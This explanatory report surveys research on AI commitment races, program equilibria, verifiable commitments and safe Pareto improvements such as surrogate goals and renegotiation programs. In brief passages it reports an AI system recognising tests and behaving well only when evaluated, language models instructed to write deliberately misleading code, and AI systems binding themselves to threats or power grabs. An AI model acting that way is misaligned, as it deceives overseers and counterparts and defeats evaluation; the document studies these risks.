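The April 2025 forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people, would not need to rush its commitments. A system has to commit before it reads its rival's commitment and before its own thinking makes it too complex for the rival to read, but it can think for a long time before reaching either point. Two capable systems could each decline to look at the other, work out a sensible demand and commit to it. Neither would gain by acting rashly, because the other would not see its commitment until both had chosen.

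The post also proposes a rule to limit the damage if the demands overlap slightly. Suppose each system demands 51% of a pie and is willing to leave the other 49%. Each physically takes half, then destroys whatever the other holds above 49%. It also destroys a further half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If *x* is what each has left,

*x* = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − *x*),

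so each ends with 47%. The extra punishment is there to discourage greed. Without it, a system could demand 70% in case its rival had asked for only 30%, and if the rival had asked for more, the system would still keep as much as a modest demand would have earned it.

The author put the chance that the solution works at 75%, but three days later reported a "potentially fatal flaw". The post assumed that a sensible system would refuse ultimatums from a rival that had made itself unable to respond to anything, in order to discourage such ultimatums. But the system could add an exception and yield only to rivals that bound themselves this way before they could have known about the exception. This would spare it some fights, and it couldn't encourage anyone to bind themselves, since it excludes those who knew. If sensible systems reason this way, rivals benefit from binding themselves early and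 without thinking, which restarts the race.

A commenter on the post suggested that refusals could still discourage such rivals. If turning into a rock often succeeded, other systems would come to suspect every rock and refuse its ultimatum, so the tactic would fail. The author thought this might be right but was less certain than before that races would end fairly. The commenter's argument works only if systems predict one another well enough that one system's refusal affects what others choose to become, and nobody has shown that they would.

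The author still thought the rule for overlapping demands could prevent a small clash from becoming a disaster. In DiGiovanni's example, where both successors demand 60%, following the rule would leave each with 20% instead of nothing. But if both demand two-thirds or more, the rule destroys the whole pie.

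## Does it help if AI systems can verify each other's commitments?

Verification would help two AI systems keep promises that both want to make. It would help much less in settling who gets what, and it could make threats as well as promises more believable.

Theorists study the ideal case with *program games*. Each player submits a program to act on its behalf, and each program receives the other's source code before choosing an action. In a program equilibrium, neither player would gain by submitting a different program. The players might be companies that design AI systems, or AI systems that build successors. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that they might also be people who write prompts for language models, with the prompts as the programs.

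In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how programs could cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma even if they play it only once. His program compares the other program's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. With Clifton's payoffs, two copies get −1 each. If one player submits a program that isn't an exact copy, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets −2 at best, so neither player has a reason to switch.

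This works because the commitment is conditional. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that no unilateral commitment leads to mutual cooperation in this game.

Tennenholtz's program is fragile, however. Andrew Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that adding a comment to one copy, which doesn't change how it runs, makes the other copy defect against it. If two laboratories independently wrote this kind of program, their versions would probably differ by more than a comment. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) lists several sturdier programs that also form cooperative equilibria. These respond to what the other program will do, regardless of how it is written.

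### Cooperation by proof

Bárász, Christiano and colleagues describe one such program, FairBot, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. As long as its logic proves only true statements, no program can exploit it, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it.

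Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first find a proof that the other will cooperate. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. FairBot's code makes it cooperate if it finds a proof of P, so the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, it can also prove P. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

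FairBots also cooperate with each other when they are written in different programming languages or use different systems of logic. Critch extended the approach to programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length, as a real computer would have to. Two copies still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

FairBot defects unless it can prove that the other program will cooperate. Reversing this default has a surprising effect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that two copies of a more trusting program, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect, defect against each other. This follows from Löb's theorem, because a proof that the program defects would make it defect. When the trusting program meets a FairBot with the same limit on its proof search, the trusting program cooperates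 and FairBot defects.

In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) also find programs that cooperate when one would expect them to defect, and argue that game theorists still understand encounters between such programs poorly. A developer couldn't safely judge one by whether its rule sounds friendly.

Cooper and colleagues warn that it may also be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

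### Cooperation by simulation

Running a program is often easier than proving something about it. Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 program, which Cooper and colleagues build on, cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies what that program does. If two copies meet, each simulates the other, and the simulated copy may start a further simulation. At every step, the chain has a probability ε of ending in cooperation. Each program in the chain then copies that cooperation, so both players cooperate.

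Suppose one player instead submits a program that always defects. With probability ε, Oesterheld's program cooperates with it and the defector gets 0. The rest of the time, Oesterheld's program sees the defection in its simulation and copies it, so the defector gets −2. The defector's average payoff is

ε × 0 + (1 − ε) × (−2) = −2 + 2ε.

The defector would have got −1 by cooperating, so if ε is below one half, it does worse by defecting or by cooperating only some of the time. A program that cooperates with probability *c* gets −2 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*c*, which is then highest when *c* is 1.

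A smaller ε makes defection less attractive but lengthens the chain of simulations.

| Chance of cooperating outright (ε) | Defector's average payoff | Average number of simulations in a chain between two copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | 1 |
| 10% | −1.8 | 9 |
| 1% | −1.98 | 99 |

The design fails if the other program can detect that it is in a simulation, because it can then cooperate there and defect in the real game. With more than two players, the simulations may also never end. If each program simulates two others, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, which is more than one when ε is below one half. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which makes their simulations stop together.

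### Many possible agreements

Tennenholtz also proved a *folk theorem*, a general result about which outcomes can be equilibria. Players can get a given set of payoffs in a program equilibrium if and only if they can reach those payoffs by choosing their actions independently and each player gets at least its guaranteed minimum, the lowest payoff that the others can force on it.

In Chicken with Clifton's payoffs, a player can guarantee at least −1 by yielding. Both players yielding can therefore be an equilibrium, and so can a win for either player. Each player independently holding firm 20% of the time can also be an equilibrium. They would then crash 4% of the time and lose 0.4 each on average, which is still better than −1. The programs can enforce any of these outcomes by holding firm against a program that deviates from it.

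Verification therefore makes peace possible but doesn't determine how the prize is divided. In the earlier dispute over a prize worth 100, A expects 50 from fighting and B expects 30, so any split that gives A between 50 and 70 can be an equilibrium. But if A submits a program that insists on 65 and B submits one that concedes at most 55, the programs will fight even though each can read the other perfectly. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, say that developers will need to coordinate on the outcomes their programs aim for, or make the programs flexible about them. One way to add flexibility is to have the programs renegotiate when their demands are incompatible.

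Duclaux and colleagues found some encouraging evidence about which equilibrium players would reach. They simulated populations of eight programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma with full access to each other's code, and let the more successful programs spread. Mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but every population ended up cooperating. However, the Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious cooperative outcome, so we can learn little about bargaining from this result.

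Verification also makes aggressive commitments more believable. Suppose A shows B a program that will fight unless A gets 69. If B can't check the program, it may suspect a bluff and refuse. If B can check the program and hasn't yet committed itself, B does better to accept 31 than to fight for an expected 30.

Clifton points out that transparency can either reduce or increase the danger from commitments. A country that closely monitors a rival is likely to notice if the rival starts building a device that would commit it to a threat, which makes it less likely that both will build one at the same time. But in a game of chicken, a driver has more reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can see it. Clifton leaves open which effect would be stronger. Much probably depends on whether both sides can inspect commitments before they are finished, while there is still a chance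 to adjust them. If they can inspect only finished ones, whoever finishes first has the advantage.

### Disclosing secrets conditionally

Verification could also address private information, one of Fearon's causes of war. If a strong country can prove its strength, it has a reason to do so, and others will then assume that a country that stays silent is weak. Economists call this *unravelling*. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a case in which unravelling fails.

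Two countries dispute territory worth 100, and each loses 10 by fighting. Country 2 would win 60% of the time if its army is strong and 20% of the time if it is weak, so it expects 50 from war if strong and 10 if weak. Country 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that the army is strong. If it can make only one offer, it does better to risk war, as A did in the earlier example of private information. Offering 10, which only a weak Country 2 would accept, is worth 78 to Country 1 on average. Offering 50, which Country 2 would accept either way, is worth 50.

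A strong Country 2 could invite inspectors, but they would also learn which of two places is the weak point in its defences. Without that knowledge, Country 1 won't attack either place, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. After an inspection, it would attack the weak point. If Country 2 loses another 15 in that attack, even an offer of 50 leaves it with only 35. Country 2 does better to keep the inspectors out and fight for an expected 50.

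DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is *conditional disclosure*. Country 2's program reveals the information only if Country 1's program is bound not to exploit the weak point and to offer a suitable share. The countries might then agree on 45 for Country 1 and 55 for Country 2, whereas war would give them 30 and 50.

They prove a folk theorem for such games, which covers every efficient outcome that gives each player at least what it could expect if the others punished it. An earlier version by the economist Françoise Forges, in which players could not verify each other's private information, had to exclude any outcome that would give a player a reason to lie. Verified disclosure removes this restriction because a player can withhold private information but can't lie about it.

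The theorem assumes that the players start with the same beliefs about what each might be hiding, that they can prove what they disclose, and that they share a trustworthy source of random numbers. Each must also be able to make its disclosures and actions depend on the other's commitment. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote that no existing human institution or AI system was transparent enough for this, and presented their result as an ideal to work towards.

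They also designed a program for conditional disclosure, based on Oesterheld's. It sometimes discloses and cooperates unconditionally, which prevents endless simulation but leaves it slightly exploitable. If *u* is the highest payoff anyone can get in the game, a player can gain at most

*u* × [1/(1 − ε)² − 1]

by submitting a different program. That is about 2% of *u* when ε is 1%, and 23% when ε is 10%.

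Another difficulty is that a party's source code may contain its secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for strategy separate from the private information. Alternatively, each system could place a copy of itself in a sealed computing environment. The copies would inspect each other fully but report only the actions and disclosures that their commitments call for. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the environment would delete its contents.

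### What could be checked in practice

The programs in these games are short, and the rules guarantee that they choose the players' actions. Neither is true of a trained AI system. Its behaviour depends on *weights*, the vast set of numbers that training adjusts, and a rival with a copy of every weight might still be unable to tell how the system would respond to a threat.

DiGiovanni and Clifton note that a system's commitments may be implicit in its weights. They doubt that independently trained systems will be able to understand each other's commitments unless their developers deliberately coordinate. Duclaux and colleagues hope that mechanistic interpretability will reveal parts of a model's internal workings that others could use to predict its behaviour, but in 2026 they still saw a wide gap between their toy programs and large neural networks.

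A rival could test the system instead of trying to read its weights, but testing has limits. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always replace its program with another that looks the same to its opponent but acts differently, pure program equilibria can produce only the pure equilibria of the ordinary game. The players then gain nothing from whatever they can see. Testing has this weakness if a system can tell tests from real negotiations, because it can behave well in the tests and do as it likes elsewhere. Duclaux and colleagues connect this with *evaluation awareness*, an AI system's ability to recognise when someone is testing it.

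Partial information can be enough if it is about the right things. Duclaux and colleagues gave each of their eight programs an imperfect signal of which program it was facing. They measured transparency, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removed. They also varied how cautious the programs were. At a caution level of 0.8, a program cooperated only if it assigned at least 80% probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with.

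With signals based on the programs' behaviour, caution at 0.8 and transparency at 0.47, every equilibrium was mutual defection. When transparency rose to 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough, while programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

These thresholds come from eight small programs in one game, so they don't show how much two real AI systems would need to know about each other. They also depend on an unsolved mathematical question about the length of certain proofs. If the answer differs from the one Duclaux and colleagues assume in their main results, high transparency still allows full cooperation, but there is no single threshold.

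Even a rival that understood the system it inspected would need to know that that system was the one acting. In Clifton's example, two robots play the Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's code, but the code may not control the hand that presses the button. Clifton calls this a "credibility gap" and suggests that *zero-knowledge proofs* might help close it. These are cryptographic methods for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

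In principle, such a proof could show that a particular answer came from a particular set of weights without revealing the weights. A secure chip could also sign a record of the software it is running, which a rival could compare with the version it had inspected, though the rival would have to trust the chip and its maker. Neither method would show how the system would behave in a new situation, or that its owner has no second system that is free to break the agreement.

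DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that two other tools might help keep code private while systems check each other's commitments. One is secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute a result together without showing each other their data. The other is a privacy-preserving version of smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* says that methods requiring agents to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical and lead to incompatible commitments.

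An AI system that nobody can read might still make a readable commitment by handing a decision to a short program. This could work well for a promise to pay, if the program controls the money. It would work less well for a promise not to attack, because the system could leave the program running and attack by other means.

### Language models that write and read programs

Language models can already write short programs of this kind. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models understand such programs and what programs they write when they compete. The submitted programs actually chose the moves in these experiments, so the models did not have to prove that their programs would do so.

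Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models could understand strategies from their code, using 239 human-written strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model read each strategy's code and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. It still scored 84.2% after the researchers removed the comments and replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it wasn't relying only on helpful labels. Other models did much better when told to reason step by step. Mistral Small, for example, went from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original code. The models made more mistakes with strategies that involved chance.

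An error rate of about one in eight may be tolerable when little is at stake. But in the version of Chicken where each side loses 1,000 in a crash, a side should hold firm only if it is more than 99.9% sure that the other will yield. Newer models may well be more accurate, but the test was fairly easy in one respect, because it measured only whether a program would defect without provocation, not how it would respond to a threat.

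Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other. They told some copies to maximise their own payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds, and the researchers repeated this ten times. The programs could read each other's code during a match. Before each new match, the models could study the opponent's previous program and rewrite their own.

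The models used two games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players collect coins on a grid. A player who takes a coin of the other player's colour gains one point, and the other player loses two.

The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Both they and the purely self-interested agents exploited the cooperative agents only moderately. The models clearly responded to one another, since another language model, acting as judge, classified only 9.9% of the later programs as having no link to the opponent's previous one. Only the deceptive agents often wrote code apparently meant to mislead.

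The programs relied most on reading the opponent's code in the first match and much less after that. By then the models could respond to earlier results and to code they had already seen. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs moved towards simple strategies that repay cooperation with cooperation. This makes it hard to say how much of the cooperation came from transparency, since people and programs also learn to cooperate in repeated games without seeing each other's code. Models may also have met these strategies in their training data, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge.

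They also used the average payoffs to calculate which types of agent would spread in a large population. In the Coin Game, the purely self-interested agents took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma because a few lines of code are enough to reward cooperation and punish defection, whereas a program for the Coin Game also has to account for movement and position.

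There is little comparable experimental work. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite an earlier study in which transparent agents trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, did not settle on cooperation. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) independently proposed using language models as approximate interpreters of each other's programs, and credits Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner with doing so first. Neither game that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested involves dividing a resource under threat.

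## Can failed bargaining be made less harmful without changing who gets what?

Programs that can read each other perfectly may still make incompatible demands. A *safe Pareto improvement* (SPI) keeps the demands the same but makes the outcome less destructive when they conflict. Parties that would have reached a deal without the SPI still reach the same deal.

Suppose two sides are playing Chicken. A side gains 1 if only the other yields, loses 1 if only it yields, and loses 10 in a crash. If each is 95% sure that the other will yield, each expects 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 from holding firm. Both would therefore reject a coin toss to decide who yields, which is worth 0 to each. Now suppose they could reduce the loss from a crash to 3 without changing how either side behaves. Each would then expect 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80 from holding firm, so both would accept the change, without having to agree on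 who should yield or who would have yielded.

The difficulty is making a crash less harmful without changing how the two sides drive. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, a milder crash makes them less likely to swerve. If each side loses 3 in a crash instead of 10, crashes become about eleven times as common, and each side's average loss from them rises from 0.1 to 0.33. If behaviour stayed the same, the average loss would fall to 0.03. Much of the theory of safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) is about how to keep behaviour the same.

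### What makes an improvement safe

Let *p* be a list of the strategies that the parties might use, such as "demand 50% whatever happens", and let *P* be the set of all such lists. In the general definition that DiGiovanni gives, an SPI is a rule *f* for modifying the strategies such that

*U*i(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *U*i(*p*) for every party *i* and every *p* in *P*,

where *U*i is party *i*'s payoff. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, also require that at least one party does strictly better for at least one *p*. The improvement is safe because it holds for every *p*, so nobody has to guess which one is real. It compares each outcome only with the outcome that it replaces, and therefore needs no standard of fairness.

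Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, who introduced SPIs in 2022, studied principals who send representatives to play a game for them. The principals don't know how their representatives will play and don't assign probabilities to the possibilities. Π(Γ) is the outcome the representatives would reach in the real game, Γ. The principals can instead tell their representatives to play a different game, Γ*s*. This game is an SPI if, for every way of playing Π that meets two assumptions, every principal likes Π(Γ*s*) at least as much as Π(Γ), judging by its own original values.

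*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) makes essentially the same two assumptions. First, players never choose an action that is worse than some other action whatever their opponents do, and removing such an action doesn't change how they play. Second, they play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure if their actions can be matched up so that each player's payoffs in one game are their payoffs in the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

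Suppose the drivers in Chicken could also use padded cars. Each side loses only 3 in a crash between padded cars, but a driver does better in an ordinary car whichever car the opponent brings, so nobody uses the padded ones. The principals could jointly tell their representatives to drive only padded cars and to treat a padded crash as if each side lost 10. The representatives would then face a game with the same structure as the original, so by the second assumption they would hold firm as often as before, but each side would lose 3 in a crash instead of 10.

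### Surrogate goals

An AI system that might face threats could make a similar change to itself. A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that a system adopts so that threats will target that goal instead of what the system's principal values. It can be almost anything the principal doesn't care about, such as preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere of a particular size. Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post, and Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* compares the extra goal to a "honeypot".

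In Clifton's threat game, a concession moves 5 from the target to the threatener. If the threat is carried out, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. Suppose the target gives in 80% of the time.

| Average result | Threat against the original goal | Threat against the surrogate goal |
|---|---|---|
| Target's loss, judged by its original goal | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 |
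| Threatener's gain | 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 2 = 3.6 | 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 2 = 3.6 |

The threatener gets just as much by threatening the surrogate, because the target still makes the same concessions. The target loses less only because failed threats no longer harm it.

This works only if the target gives in to surrogate threats exactly as often as it did to threats against its original goal. If it gave in 60% of the time, a surrogate threat would be worth 2.2 to the threatener, who would go back to threatening the original goal because that threat is worth 3.6. If the target gave in 90% of the time, the threatener's gain would rise to 4.3, and some threats that weren't worth making before would become profitable.

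The target's original goal gives it a reason to refuse every surrogate threat, because the punishment doesn't harm that goal. For the surrogate to work, the target therefore has to care about it, or bind itself to act as if it did. DiGiovanni notes that the target needn't change its preferences in general. It can adopt a narrower bargaining policy that is *concession-equivalent*, meaning that the target is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against its original goal that would be slightly worse for the threatener to carry out. The threatener then has a reason to choose the surrogate threat, because carrying it out is slightly less bad for the threatener.

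The difference may have to be larger if the threatener doubts the policy. Suppose it thinks there is a 5% chance that the target secretly doesn't care about the surrogate and will always refuse. It then expects a concession 76% of the time. If the threatener loses *x* by punishing a refusal, a surrogate threat is worth 3.8 − 0.24*x* to it. This is at least the 3.6 it expects from threatening the original goal only if *x* is about 0.83 or less, whereas it loses 2 by carrying out a threat against the original goal.

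A surrogate that is cheap to attack weakens the target's bargaining position, however. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models this using the Nash solution. If carrying out the threat would cost the target *T* and the threatener *C*, and *α* is the threat's credibility on a scale from 0 to 1, the target hands over

*R* = *α*(*T* − *C*)/2.

With a fully credible threat and *T* at 10, the target hands over 4 if *C* is 2 and about 4.6 if *C* is 0.83. The target would probably still accept this to avoid the punishment, but its bargaining position has changed slightly. The target may also set the incentive wrongly, because neither side usually knows exactly how attractive the two kinds of threat are relative to each other, as Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*.

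### Simulated wars and second attempts at a deal

Two parties could also agree to simulated conflict, in which a war simulator settles the dispute instead of a real war. This is an SPI if both bargain as they would have anyway and use the simulator only when talks fail. In the earlier dispute over a prize worth 100, a real war is worth 50 to A and 30 to B, while an accurate simulation is worth 60 to A and 40 to B.

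Both must keep bargaining as if failure were worth 50 to A and 30 to B. If they used the new figures, A would refuse any share below 60 and B any share below 40, so they could agree only on a 60–40 split. Before, they could have agreed on anything that gave A between 50 and 70. More of their disputes would then go to the simulator. That does little harm as long as both honour the result, but if either makes the same higher demands of a rival without a simulator, it will get into more real wars.

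DiGiovanni mentions single combat and "counting coup", in which warriors on the North American plains won honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him, as historical precedents, but warns of important differences. One is presumably that an army whose champion had lost could still fight, whereas an AI system might be able to bind itself to the result.

Simulated conflict is one use of a *renegotiation program*, which gives the parties a second chance after their original strategies have clashed. The program starts with its original strategy and departs from it only if that strategy leads to conflict and the other program also renegotiates. It then proposes something better for both sides, and acts on the proposal only if the other program has proposed the same thing.

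In DiGiovanni's example, A and B are negotiating over the values of a successor system. A's original strategy is to demand a 50% share whatever happens. B's is to demand 80% and trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so B triggers the device. With renegotiation programs, A and B make the same demands and still refuse to move. But both programs then propose that each side try to take over without using a doomsday device, and both sides do so.

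The result is still a fight for power, which could be terrible for everyone else, but it is an SPI because both A and B prefer it to the device. It would also have been an SPI if their demands had been compatible, since the second stage would never have begun.

### Why a party might refuse

Everyone gains if everyone adopts the same SPI, but each party decides for itself whether to take part. A may worry that B will demand more once it knows that failure is less dangerous. For example, B might demand only 50% if the device were the only alternative to a deal, but 80% if A has agreed to a milder fight. A can guard against this by designing its program not to renegotiate if B's program shows that it would have demanded less from an opponent that didn't renegotiate.

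This condition doesn't protect A from a B that never renegotiates. Such a B may still demand more because it sees A's willingness to renegotiate as a sign of weakness. A has nothing to withhold from B, so it needs some other reason to believe that B won't demand more.

The parties may also insist on different improvements. A might propose a lottery with even odds while B proposes a simulated war that it expects to win. Both parties would prefer either proposal to the doomsday device, but if the proposals don't match, B triggers the device. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the *SPI selection problem*. It resembles the original bargaining problem but can be milder. If every proposal would remove the worst outcome, both sides gain a lot from any of them.

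### A limited guarantee

DiGiovanni and colleagues asked how much of the selection problem parties could solve without agreeing on a particular SPI. They illustrate it with two AI assistants arranging a meeting. Assistant 1's payoff comes first.

| | 2 chooses slot 1 | 2 chooses slot 2 | 2 chooses slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 chooses slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **1 chooses slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
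| **1 chooses slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each assistant may hold out for its favourite slot because it expects the other to give way. If neither does, there is no meeting. If both use programs that fall back on slot 3, each gets a payoff of 1, the same as if it had accepted the other's favourite.

The *Pareto meet minimum* consists of each party's lowest payoff among the outcomes that cannot be improved for one party without harming another. When two parties divide a resource worth 100, the lowest payoff for each is 0, because the other could get everything. Suppose that failed talks would otherwise leave each party at −1,000. Guaranteeing the Pareto meet minimum would ensure that each gets at least 0, which would prevent the catastrophe without guaranteeing either party any particular share of the resource.

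To reach this minimum, each program lists the outcomes it would accept in place of a clash. If the two lists overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap. The simpler kind of renegotiation instead requires both parties to name the same outcome. The shared rule shouldn't cause a new dispute, because a party that dislikes it can shorten its list to compensate.

Each program can also adjust its list after reading the other program. Without this, a party could lose by adding a fallback. If both parties would accept a deal that is good for A, but A also lists the minimum, the shared rule might pick the minimum instead. A should therefore add the minimum only when the two programs would otherwise reach a worse outcome.

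The fallback A adds must not reward B for refusing a deal. In the division of 100, suppose A demands 80. B gets 20 if it accepts and 0 if the parties fall back on the minimum, so the fallback gives B no reason to refuse. If A instead offered to fall back on an even split, B would get more by refusing the 20.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, if the parties hold certain beliefs about each other, adding these fallback outcomes never lowers a party's expected payoff. If every party adds them whenever it has nothing to lose, no party ends up with less than its Pareto meet minimum, so none does worse than it would by conceding fully. They also show that the parties can't always do better than this minimum, since a party confident enough of getting its favourite outcome has no reason to offer a more generous fallback.

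The theorem is about ideal programs, and it assumes that the parties know each other's payoffs, read each other's code accurately and choose their programs independently. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work in which the main argument didn't seem to need independent choices, but says this still needs checking. A party must also be able to verify what the other program would have done in different circumstances. A surrogate goal might avoid that requirement, because the rival would only have to check that the system running the negotiation had really changed its goal.

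The theorem's most doubtful assumption is that A is certain B won't respond to A's added fallback by removing outcomes that A likes from B's own list. DiGiovanni and colleagues argued that B would have no reason to do so, because A has added nothing that is better for B and worse for A than the outcome the two would otherwise have reached.

But Lukas Finnveden pointed out a flaw in their second algorithm, which offers the fallback to any opponent that uses the same type of program. In the example, if B accepts only deals that give it 80 or more, it risks a payoff of −1,000 without A's fallback but only 0 with it. B therefore has less to lose by renegotiating aggressively, and A could be worse off for having made the offer.

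A possible repair is for A to offer the fallback only if B doesn't shorten its list in response. In April 2026 DiGiovanni thought this would probably be straightforward but had not formally confirmed that it worked. In July a correction to the authors' summary of the paper called the original argument "pretty questionable". It described a repair that seemed promising, though the correction's author was not very confident in it. The theorem still follows from its assumptions, but there is now much less reason to think that real systems would satisfy them.

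Another objection is that a system that fears exploitation may avoid reading its rival's program closely and rely on a crude cue, such as whether the rival uses SPIs at all. It might then demand more from every rival that uses them. DiGiovanni credits this objection to James Faville and Finnveden and treats it as unresolved.

### Does safer conflict encourage harder bargaining?

Vojtech Kovarik, whose objection DiGiovanni cites, argues that to judge surrogate goals we need to look beyond a single threat and consider whether the parties will meet again, what they know about each other, and whether they have had time to adapt to the use of surrogates. Once surrogates become common, targets have a reason to ignore threats they would once have taken seriously, and threateners have a reason to make threats they would not have dared before.

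The threat game shows how this could happen. As long as threateners aim at the surrogate, a target that gives in 80% of the time loses 4 on average, and one that gives in 60% of the time loses 3. If successful policies spread, targets will give in less and less often. Threateners will eventually notice and return to threatening what the targets really value.

Kovarik still expects surrogates and SPIs to work in some settings, but mostly to achieve what parties could already achieve with contracts and some transparency. His objection is strongest when parties can keep revising their policies, and weaker when a system can bind itself once, in a way others can check, before it knows which threats it will face.

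Oesterheld raises a different problem, which he calls a gap in the theoretical justification for SPIs. Proving that an SPI is better than the default doesn't show that it is better than the party's other options. A target that can bind itself to care about platinum spheres can presumably also bind itself to refuse all threats. If threateners learned of this policy and were deterred, the target would lose nothing, whereas it would lose 4 with the surrogate goal. The proof therefore leaves open why the target should choose the surrogate goal.

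One answer is that a target can both refuse threats and adopt a surrogate goal. A target that refuses all threats still loses 10 whenever it meets a threatener that punishes regardless, but if the punishment falls on a surrogate, the target loses nothing that it originally valued. DiGiovanni and colleagues take this approach, looking for SPIs that improve any strategy a party might choose, so that no strategy is treated as the default. Oesterheld has discussed another answer, in which the system first adopts the surrogate goal and only then decides how to respond to threats, treating harm to the surrogate as real.

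Neither answer ensures that the original strategy stays the same. An SPI doesn't raise the demands parties feed into it, but a party that expects to be protected may start with a higher demand, as an insured driver may take more risks. Its rivals can foresee this and may refuse to take part. DiGiovanni proposes two conditions they might require, but calls both definitions provisional.

*Participation independence* means that a party makes the same demand whether or not its rival takes part in the SPI, so the rival does not face a higher demand by taking part. In the model of DiGiovanni and colleagues, this condition and the belief assumptions together give each party sufficient reason to take part.

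*Foreknowledge independence* requires a party to make the same demand it would have made if it had known in advance that its rival would not take part. Suppose A demands 60% from everyone because it expects most rivals to use SPIs, but would have demanded 50% from a rival it knew would not. A satisfies participation independence, because its demand doesn't depend on whether this rival takes part. But it violates foreknowledge independence, because its expectations about SPIs have raised its demand.

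The difference matters when A meets a rival that demands 50% and doesn't use SPIs. They would have split the resource evenly if A didn't know about SPIs, but now they fight. Suppose every rival demands 50%, one in a hundred doesn't use SPIs, and each side loses 1,000 in a real conflict. Because of A's higher demand, each side then loses an average of 10 per negotiation from real conflicts alone. If the whole resource is worth 100, that is as much as A would gain from a rival that gave in to the higher demand.

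Some SPI researchers consider foreknowledge independence important, but DiGiovanni admits that the argument for requiring it is less clear than the argument for participation independence. The requirement would also be hard to satisfy. Oesterheld gives the example of someone who will hand their resources to an AI system in 20 years. If they know that the system will have a surrogate goal, they may make many decisions differently in the meantime, including how to train it. This is a reason to adopt a surrogate goal before making other bargaining commitments, because whoever sets the demands should still have something to lose from threats. Early commitments could even rule out SPIs altogether.

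### Promises that others can check afterwards

Surrogate goals and altered instructions require deep transparency, because a rival has to believe that a system or representative treats a harmless loss as a serious one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld look for safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) that rely only on promises others can check were kept. The parties could then enforce the promises through courts or reputation, and play the game themselves rather than through representatives.

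The main example is a dispute between two countries over a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each country can claim either the disputed part or the full seaway, including the part in the other's territory, and can do so by announcement or by sending its navy. If only one country claims the full seaway, it provokes international outrage, so by default both claim only the disputed part. They then face a version of Chicken over whether to send the navy.

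If one country sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both expect to get close to 5, no single plan can satisfy them, because the highest total available is 7. They can instead play a *token game*. Each secretly writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. They promise in advance which real actions, or which lottery over real actions, will follow from each combination.

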